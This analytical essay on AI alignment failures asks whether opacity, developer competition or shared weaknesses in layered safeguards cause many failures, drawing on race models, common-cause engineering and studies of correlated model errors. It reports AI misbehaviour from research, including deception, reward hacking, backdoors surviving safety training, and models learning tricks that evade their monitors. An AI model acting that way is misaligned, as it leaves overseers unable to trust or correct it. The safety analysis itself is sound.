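To remove opacity, researchers would need to set a model's goals directly. The closest they have come is an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. Nobody interrupted it during testing, but its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test involving invented software bugs, and from 0.38 to 0.05 on one involving deceptive instructions. When the researchers removed the model's internal patterns for words such as "ethical", the first score rose back to 0.22. This suggests that the training had changed something inside the model, and that they knew roughly what it was. But the experiment doesn't show that opacity causes several failures, because both tests measured dishonesty, and adding good training is a treatment, which can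 reduce a failure without removing its cause.

For the weak claim, AuditBench offers a useful comparison on the second test, whether more of the cause brings more failure. Some of its models were much harder to audit than others. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on one group trained on documents, and did far worse on models trained on demonstrations. But training had put a hidden behaviour into every model, so being harder to read made the behaviour harder to find but did not cause it. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for the strong claim, which would give developers more or less control over what a model learns and count the failures.

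Opacity also fails the third test for reward hacking. Picking the highest-rated of 100 answers involves no learned goal, yet it favours overrated answers. Better control over learned goals would not fix a bad reward that developers chose.

The strong claim leads us to expect surprises, but not any particular one. The persona explanation is more useful for prediction. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before the test detected any misalignment. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad data reached 25 to 75 percent, depending on the subject.

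The persona features thus support the idea of a common source, but they also weaken the claim that learned goals are opaque, because researchers found them. They may also help developers choose what a model learns. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that developers can use directions of this kind to identify training data that will give a model an unwanted persona, so they could remove that data before training.

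Researchers who can find a feature may still be unable to control how it forms. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that removing a set of persona directions from a finished model's activations abolished misalignment. Removing them from the weight updates during training did not, because training still produced the persona by another route. This is decent evidence for a limited version of the strong claim.

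### Whether the result carries over to more capable systems

Someone who believes the strong claim can reply that a villain found in a fine-tuned GPT-4o is weak evidence about the goals of a far more capable system. GPT-4o learned its villains from human writing, so it is unsurprising that researchers recognised one. In point 33, Yudkowsky argues that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien". A system shaped by years of reinforcement learning might have goals unlike those of any character in human writing, and a tool that reads out English words would be a poor way to find them.

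The evidence for this reply is mixed. When the OpenAI researchers rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, it too became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, so a human character can emerge from reward alone. But the o3-mini that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers also concede that their case was easy, because they already knew the misbehaviour, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing a model before and after brief training.

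I think the reply is reasonable. But if features in today's models are a poor guide to the goals of later ones, then emergent misalignment is also poor evidence that failures in those later systems will share a cause. Someone who sets aside the persona features to defend opacity can't also use them to argue that many failures have the same cause.

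## Testing competition between developers as the shared cause

A developer who can't tell what goals a network has learned could delay releasing it until someone can. The argument for competition as the shared cause is that a company with rivals won't wait. Finishing first brings in customers and money, and safety work means giving up some of both, so companies keep using crude rewards, hurried raters and networks they can't interpret long after the faults of these methods are well known.

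Competition between developers would be a cause of alignment failure if it pushed a company to train its models with a cheaper reward signal, but if it only shortened the tests before release, it would instead be a condition that makes failure unrecoverable.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how developers trade safety for speed. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

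A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking, since a team gains little by cutting corners when differences in skill are large.

Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start at total safety. If one team lowers s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, which is worth about 0.01. In return it accepts an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs 0.005. Cutting safety pays, and the other team can do the same sum. They keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

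s × e / μ = 1 / n

which gives s = μ / (en) = 1/2. Each team still wins half the time, exactly as before, but the probability of disaster has gone from zero to 50 percent.

The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
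| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Danger usually rises with the number of teams, and it falls when skill matters more or the teams dislike one another less. Surprisingly, danger is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. If they know everyone's, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and if they know only their own, the weak teams take the risks. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy could damage the trust teams would need to agree on higher safety levels.

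The most important assumption here is that s = 1 is always available, meaning any team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. A team with no rivals would do that and face no risk. Rivalry is therefore the only source of disaster in the model by assumption, so the model can't be used as evidence that rivalry is the only source in reality.

If full precautions would work only with probability q, an AI built at safety level s succeeds with probability q × s. This reduces the value of every success by the same factor, so the two teams still settle on s = 1/2. Much of the disagreement about competition is about q, which determines how much of the danger comes from the race. If q is 0.95, the probability of disaster is about 52 percent with a race and 5 percent without one, so most of the danger comes from competition. If q is 0.4, the figures are 80 and 60 percent.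 Ending the race would still be well worth doing, but most of the danger would come from not knowing how to build a safe system at any speed.

### Wider accounts of competition

Three other accounts consider kinds of competition beyond a race between laboratories. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks considers competition among AI systems themselves. He argues that if systems vary, pass on their traits to later versions and spread at different rates, selection will shape them whatever their designers intended. He expects pressure on companies and armies to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

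*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Andrew Critch, 2021) imagines an economy of automated companies that trade with one another ever faster until they use up resources that people need to live. Stopping any one company would make no difference, because another would take its place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI replaces that work and participation, people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power.

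Only Hendrycks treats competition as a cause of the failures on the usual lists. In his account, selection produces the deceptive and power-seeking systems. Critch and Kulveit describe disasters that could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, which is a reason to add an entry to a failure list rather than merge existing ones. A monopoly on AI development would have limited power to prevent these disasters, because the businesses using the AI would still compete with each other.

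### Models that compete for customers

El and Zou (2025) came closest to an experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people who compared two versions of each message, and training reinforced the version most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

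GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles for falsehoods and other harms. The table shows the results for the variant with comments. The win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Win rate | False or misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
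| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou measured five kinds of harm across both variants, and harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate as they became more popular. Most of the rates stayed low. For example, the 188.6 percent rise in disinformation that the abstract reports for Qwen was an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts.

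Models could also become more dishonest without becoming much more successful. In the simpler variant, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57 percent while its win rate barely changed. The abstract also makes the link between votes and disinformation in elections look closer than it was, because it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The gains do seem to carry over to people in at least one case, since human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

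El and Zou describe the cause as market competition, but they varied the training objective and not the number of rival developers. The two versions that competed for each audience came from the same model. A company with no competitors could run the same training to sell more headphones. The results are good evidence that an audience's approval is a risky reward, which fits what Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators, but they don't show that competition from another company leads a developer to choose that reward.

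More rivals could also matter because a market in which ten sellers make a pitch would tend to reward a more overrated winner than a market with two. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, where rating errors varied as much as quality, the best-rated of ten answers was overrated by 1.1 points, compared with only about 0.4 for the better-rated of two. But one seller who tried out ten pitches would get the same result as ten sellers with one pitch each, so this effect depends only on the number of attempts.

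### What developers did in 2026

Rivalry clearly weakened some safety commitments in 2026. In February, Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts for a leader with a rival just behind it. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

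The leading companies then slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 19 August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused", though no formal agreement required it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after the breach of its network restrictions. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

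In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and limits, and finally try to include authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September, advocated similar measures for the industry.

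On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

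These decisions count against the idea that a company in a close race can't be cautious. How much they count depends on how much of a sacrifice they were, which outsiders can't easily tell. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Its share price rose by about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, although a stock index also added the company that day. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

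Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that he wants binding rules because a single company that ignored the measures could endanger the public. The embedded evaluators address part of this problem. In the race model, learning about a rival's capability usually makes matters worse, but the evaluators would provide information about the rival's precautions, which the model doesn't cover. A company that can confirm its rival is being careful has less reason to fear that its own care will be wasted.

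Competition may also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then tend to take more interest in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety. He considers that a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

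### A developer without rivals

Nobody has removed competition from the development of frontier AI, so the removal test can't be run yet. The third test, whether the failures are rare where the cause is absent, is easier to apply, and its results count against competition as the shared cause. The agent that ran past the coin, the agent that blocked the camera and the models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code all came out of research projects, and the people who trained them were not rushing a product to market. The faults lay in the reward or the training data, and a careful developer with no competitors should expect the same results from the same reward and data.

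Competition could still be the shared cause if researchers borrow their methods from an industry that chose them for speed. Without rivals, developers might have spent ten years on a slower and better method, but only if such a method exists, and caution alone wouldn't produce one. A company without rivals could more easily accept the loss of good strategies that MONA can cause, but it would still face the single-step hacks that MONA doesn't prevent.

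No one yet knows whether more competition between developers leads to more failures. The five models that AISI caught trying to cheat came from two companies under heavy pressure from each other, so comparing them shows little about how less pressure would affect failures. Comparing models from different years doesn't help much either, because models became more capable while the market changed.

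Competition is better at predicting which failures will last. It predicts that companies will quickly repair faults that annoy customers, such as a coding assistant that deletes files, and will be slower to repair faults that customers enjoy, such as flattery, or can't see, such as a concealed shortcut. El and Zou make a related point about deceptive advertising, which usually harms the public rather than the company. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is a counterexample, though it came only after release. If companies with few rivals repaired the faults customers enjoy as quickly as the ones that annoy them, that would be good evidence that competition makes some failures last.

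A monopoly would also have its own dangers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competitors can also check each other's research, as Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda did for Anthropic. A sole developer could still be impatient, short of money or afraid of a foreign government.

Listing competition as a separate failure alongside reward hacking and deception would therefore count the same disasters twice, because competition acts through those failures or through its effect on the tests that would have caught them.

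### What extra time would change

If competition is harmful because it leaves less time, the value of ending it depends on how people would use the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how alignment fails. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

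A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog says that definitively solving the alignment problem could easily take many years, and lists competition in the industry among the reasons to doubt that it will be solved in time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also expects that many years of slowdown will be needed. He infers that the United States probably can't manage this alone, because its lead over China is much shorter.

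Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also estimated how much time the November measures would gain. His group's model projects that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from one group's model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that pausing one part of development gains far less time than the pause lasts.

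In the extended race model, time and caution both lower the probability of disaster. Suppose q is 0.4 and the race holds s at 0.5, which makes the probability of disaster 80 percent. Ending the race raises s to 1 and lowers the probability to 60 percent. If researchers then use the extra years to raise q to 0.6, it falls to 40 percent. Half of the improvement comes from taking known precautions and half from discovering better ones. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* relies on the gain from better precautions, since its basic argument is that in some realistic scenarios humanity won't survive unless alignment research gets more time.

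Yudkowsky doubts that restraint by the big companies would be enough. In point 4 of MIRI's edition of his list, he argues that it only postpones the deadline, because computing power keeps spreading and algorithms keep improving until weaker groups can build the same thing. Only a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline. He treats the deadline and the single critical try as separate problems, and thinks that either alone would be a terrible threat by historical standards. A developer with no rivals and unlimited time would still have only one critical try.

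## Measuring how far safeguards fail together

A developer who gets only one critical try can't repair its safeguards after they fail, and most developers plan to use several. A second safeguard adds less protection the more often it fails when the first one does. Nuclear engineers have been trying to measure how often safeguards fail together for decades.

### Two pumps with one flaw

Suppose a nuclear plant has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the reactor if the main supply stops. Each pump fails to start in 10 percent of tests, a rate far too high for a real pump but chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail in 1 percent of tests. But both contain seals from the same faulty batch, which soften in hot weather, so on a hot enough day neither pump can cool the reactor.

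The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, has concluded from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, since they can defeat the redundancy designed into them. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) divides the analysis into four stages:

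1. Analysts model the system to find which combinations of failed parts would stop it from working. Here, both pumps have to fail.
2. They pick out groups of parts that could plausibly fail together, for example because they share a design, an environment or a maintenance crew.
3. They add the shared failures of each group to the model, choose a probability formula for them, and estimate its values from records of past failures.
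4. They calculate how likely the whole system is to fail, and check how much the answer changes when the estimates do.

In this procedure, "common-cause failure" covers only shared failures whose causes are not already in the model. If both pumps draw water from one tank, the analysts can add the tank to the model as a part that may fail. If they then also counted an empty tank as a common-cause failure, they would repeat the mistake of counting deception twice.

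Under the guide, analysts should also consider near-failures. For example, when a pump leaks oil but still works, the leak gives some evidence of how pumps fail. A later NRC guide describes how staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' equipment reports for shared failures and code them in a database.

### How much each extra layer adds

The simplest formula for the third stage is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component in the group, while the rest occur independently. If each component fails with probability p, the probability that all n of them fail is approximately

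P(all fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The first term is the shared cause, and the second is coincidence.

Suppose the plant has tested its pair of pumps 500 times and recorded 100 failures in those 1,000 starts. Twenty of the failures occurred in ten tests in which a single cause stopped both pumps, so β is 20/100, or 0.2. The probability that both pumps fail is then

0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264

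or about 2.6 percent. In 500 tests, that comes to 13 double failures, made up of the ten with a shared cause and about three coincidences.

| Components | All fail, if independent | All fail, β = 0.05 | All fail, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

With β at 0.2, a third pump lowers the probability of total failure from 2.6 to 2.1 percent, and adding more pumps can never bring it below 2 percent. Two pumps with a β of 0.05 are safer than a hundred with a β of 0.2.

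A less reliable safeguard of a different kind can also reduce the risk more than a reliable one of the same kind. Suppose the plant has an emergency water tank on a hill, which fails 30 percent of the time for reasons unrelated to the pumps. Adding it to the two pumps cuts the probability of total failure from 2.6 percent to about 0.8 percent (2.6 × 0.3), whereas a third pump would cut it only to 2.1 percent.

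The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component, when a bad batch of seals might ruin only two pumps out of three. One NRC report found the technique conservative, with estimates sometimes too high by several orders of magnitude. So the conclusion that extra layers soon stop helping is best supported for causes that affect every layer.

### Programs that separate people wrote

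Spare pumps are useful partly because pumps wear out at different times. Software faults come from design rather than wear. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) noted that the success of redundant hardware therefore doesn't immediately carry over to software.

In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 separately prepared versions of one program. Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, recounts that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in the same way on the same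 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the problem they had set. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two accused these critics of describing it inaccurately. The result means that a calculation that assumes independent failures will overestimate the benefit of voting, though voting can still be useful.

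Eckhardt and Lee had a simple explanation for why people who never spoke to one another would make overlapping mistakes, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. The probability that two versions both fail is then

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the inputs differ in difficulty. Independence would give only the first term. Unless every input is equally hard, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

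For example, suppose one input in ten is hard. A program fails on 55 percent of hard inputs and 5 percent of easy ones, so it fails on 10 percent overall. Two programs both fail on 3.25 percent of inputs, three on 1.7 percent and ten on about 0.025 percent. Each extra program still helps, because it fails on only about half of the hard inputs, but it helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. If every program failed on all the hard inputs, the probability of them all failing together would never drop below 10 percent. So a developer deciding whether to add a fourth safeguard should ask whether some failures would get past any safeguard of that type.

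Cost used to discourage people from writing the same program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with this approach, now that language models have made extra versions cheap. But 27 versions from one language model, or from several similar ones, may well share more faults than 27 versions written by different people.

### Errors that language models share

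Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

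Using models from different companies reduced shared errors surprisingly little. Two models from the same company made matching errors more often than two from different companies, but only by about 7 percentage points in the larger collection and about 2 in the smaller one. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

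Suppose a safeguard uses one AI to check another by answering the same questions, and raises an alarm when the answers differ. Suppose the checker is wrong on 30 percent of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If their answers match 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the check misses 18 percent of the first model's errors, compared with 10 percent if they match a third of the time.

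Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers ranked the same applicants and each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers ranking at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would fail to get an interview anywhere. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent failed to get one. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the shared rejections were errors.

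Accuracy causes a similar problem for any measure of agreement, because two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than by chance, and 1 means they always err together.

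The same formula works for safeguards. Suppose developers plant 200 faults and run two monitors on them. Each monitor misses 20 faults, and 11 of the missed faults are the same, where independent monitors would have about two in common. The monitors get the same result on 182 faults, or 91 percent, compared with 82 percent for independent ones, so

k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The second monitor catches 90 percent of all the faults, but it catches only 9 of the 20 that the first one missed.

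Goel and colleagues' version of the measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. They applied it to 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. If this continues, AI monitors will become less independent while people come to depend on them more.

The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. Yet on multiple-choice questions, the Llama model answered 51 percent correctly and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

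Polling more models doesn't reliably fix shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority did not always choose it. The paper attributes the vote's shortfall to correlated errors, though part of it could come from giving weak models as many votes as the best one.

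Some apparent agreement on errors comes from flawed questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Even if each model had got 80 percent of the questions wrong, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. On seven of the 160, at least 36 models chose the same answer. Six of those seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. Most of the other 153 had a single correct answer, so flawed questions explain only the most extreme agreement.

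These errors all come from tests of knowledge and reasoning. Two models that misremember the same law might still differ in how readily they notice sabotage or report it. The results are a good reason to doubt that AI monitors are independent, but we can't use them to estimate β for any real pair of safeguards. Goel and colleagues mention a more relevant case. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two methods function in much the same way.

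### Seven alignment methods compared

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines how far alignment methods fail together. It gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if they are independent, and in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated. In the beta-factor model, even a β of 1 percent raises the probability to one in a thousand, ten million times higher than if the safeguards were independent.

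Their comparison includes reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, along with five other methods:

- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering steers a network through its internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, much as OpenAI's researchers did with the toxic persona.
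- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, with explicit uncertainty, but does not pursue goals in the world.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI to reproduce the combined result, and repeats the process.

Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions under which a method might fail. In this table, "yes" means they judge the method prone to failure under that condition.

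| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Strong deceptive tendencies emerge early in training | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
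| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Alignment training generalizes in dangerous ways | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The three cheapest methods have almost identical entries. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization match exactly, and human feedback differs only on collusion, because it involves no second AI. If a developer used all three, every layer would still be exposed to the same five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three kinds of safety training together failed to remove a backdoor that made a model misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger.

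Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. If debate works, it should expose a deceptive system that representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering does not depend on a human judge, and it could suppress the persona features behind emergent misalignment. In the table, dangerous generalization is the only weakness they share. But as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model, so debate is still largely theoretical.

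Scientist AI and representation engineering share no weakness in the table, but the pair is weaker than this suggests because the first condition works differently from the rest. A company that thinks Scientist AI is too expensive won't build it, and adding representation engineering doesn't make it cheaper, so the company would have only representation engineering.

The entries are Dung and Mai's own judgements, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. Their text does not always match their table, and the published version keeps the mismatches of the 2025 preprint. In the most important mismatch, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, and it shares two of them with representation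 engineering (deception and dangerous generalization) instead of only the second. The text also treats extreme abilities as a definite problem for Scientist AI, but the table marks this as "unclear". The discussion says representation engineering is prone only to deception, but both the table and the section on the method add dangerous generalization.

Even a table without mistakes could not give the probability that two methods fail together, because a "yes" means only that the chance of failure under that condition is not negligible. Suppose deception emerges early in 10 percent of projects. If two methods each fail half the time when it does, independently of each other, both fail because of deception in 2.5 percent of projects. If each always fails when it does, both fail because of deception in 10 percent. The table would show "yes" for both methods in either case.

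The comparison also leaves out monitoring, testing before release and other ways of limiting the harm from a system that is already misaligned. Dung and Mai consider these promising because they differ so much from those in the table, so a developer's full set of safeguards may be more varied than the methods compared here.

Still, if Dung and Mai are right, even a cause that explains few of the entries on a failure list could do a great deal of damage to the safeguards. The table lists dangerous generalization as a failure condition for six of the seven methods, more than any other condition. The generalization gap explained flattery and rigged tests poorly, but it could disable most of the methods that developers hope to combine. The table lists the difficulty of judging an AI's work for four methods, including all three cheap ones.

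### Where the comparison with pumps breaks down

Supporters of layered safeguards can accept most of this and still think that stacking imperfect methods is the best plan available. Wide margins and spare supports make bridges safe even though they can still be destroyed, and computer networks rely on overlapping defences for similar reasons. Some safeguards also strengthen others. An AI with less computing power or fewer permissions is less able to defeat its monitor. An AI that doesn't know which safeguards are in place would have to probe for them, which risks setting off an alarm.

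Layers do sometimes work this way. In OpenAI's network breach of September 2026, the restrictions failed but the monitor did not.

However, a calculation like the one for pumps depends on records of failures, and AI developers have very few. A plant can test the same type of pump for years, while AI companies replace their models every few months and change the safeguards along with them. Near-failures, such as a pump leaking oil, are the best substitute, but AI companies choose which of theirs to publish.

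Planted faults could supply some of the missing data, because developers can run a model thousands of times at little cost. To be 95 percent confident that two safeguards fail together less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts without a joint failure. That is feasible for a coding assistant, but the result would apply only to faults like the planted ones. Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. They were considering ordinary programs, which don't change in response to tests as an AI model might.

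The more serious difference is that AI systems, unlike pumps, can change in response to the safeguards around them. Suppose two monitors each independently miss 10 percent of the tricks a model might try, so that 1 percent get past both. If the model picked its tricks at random, the two monitors would stop 99 percent of them. Now suppose developers train the model and withhold the reward whenever either monitor flags a trick. As in the earlier example with one monitor, training favours the tricks that go undetected, until nearly every trick the model tries gets past both monitors, even though neither has become less accurate.

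A third independent monitor would reduce the share of tricks that escape detection to 0.1 percent, but this would mostly delay the problem. A trick that earns more reward will still come to dominate the model's behavior even if it is rarer at first, unless it is so rare that the model never finds it.

Keeping the safeguards secret doesn't fully solve this, because a model can learn about the monitors from its rewards even if no one describes them to it. Systems may also look for this information themselves, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in the Hugging Face attack.

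Developers can keep one monitor out of training and use it only on the finished model. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for evading that monitor, so the monitor's record on planted faults should predict its later performance better than the records of monitors used in training. It may still miss the tricks that fooled the others if it has the same blind spots, which is a reason to build it on a different model or principle. The protection also disappears if developers respond to each alarm by retraining the model until the alarm stops, because they are then training the model against that monitor too.

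## Calculating the probability of failure when causes are shared

Two safeguards that fail for the same reason protect less than two that fail independently. But the more the dangers on a list depend on one another, the lower the chance that at least one of them occurs.

Suppose a list names ten possible failures, each with a probability of 20 percent. If they are independent, the probability of at least one is

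1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent. If they always occur together, it is 20 percent, because the ten entries describe one event. The ten-failure model from earlier, in which a root cause is present with a probability of 20 percent and raises each failure's probability from 5 to 80 percent, falls in between:

1 − (0.2 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.52

Each failure has the same 20 percent probability in all three cases, so nobody could find the difference by studying the failures one at a time. About 32 of the 52 percentage points come from when the root is absent, because ten separate 5 percent chances still add up.

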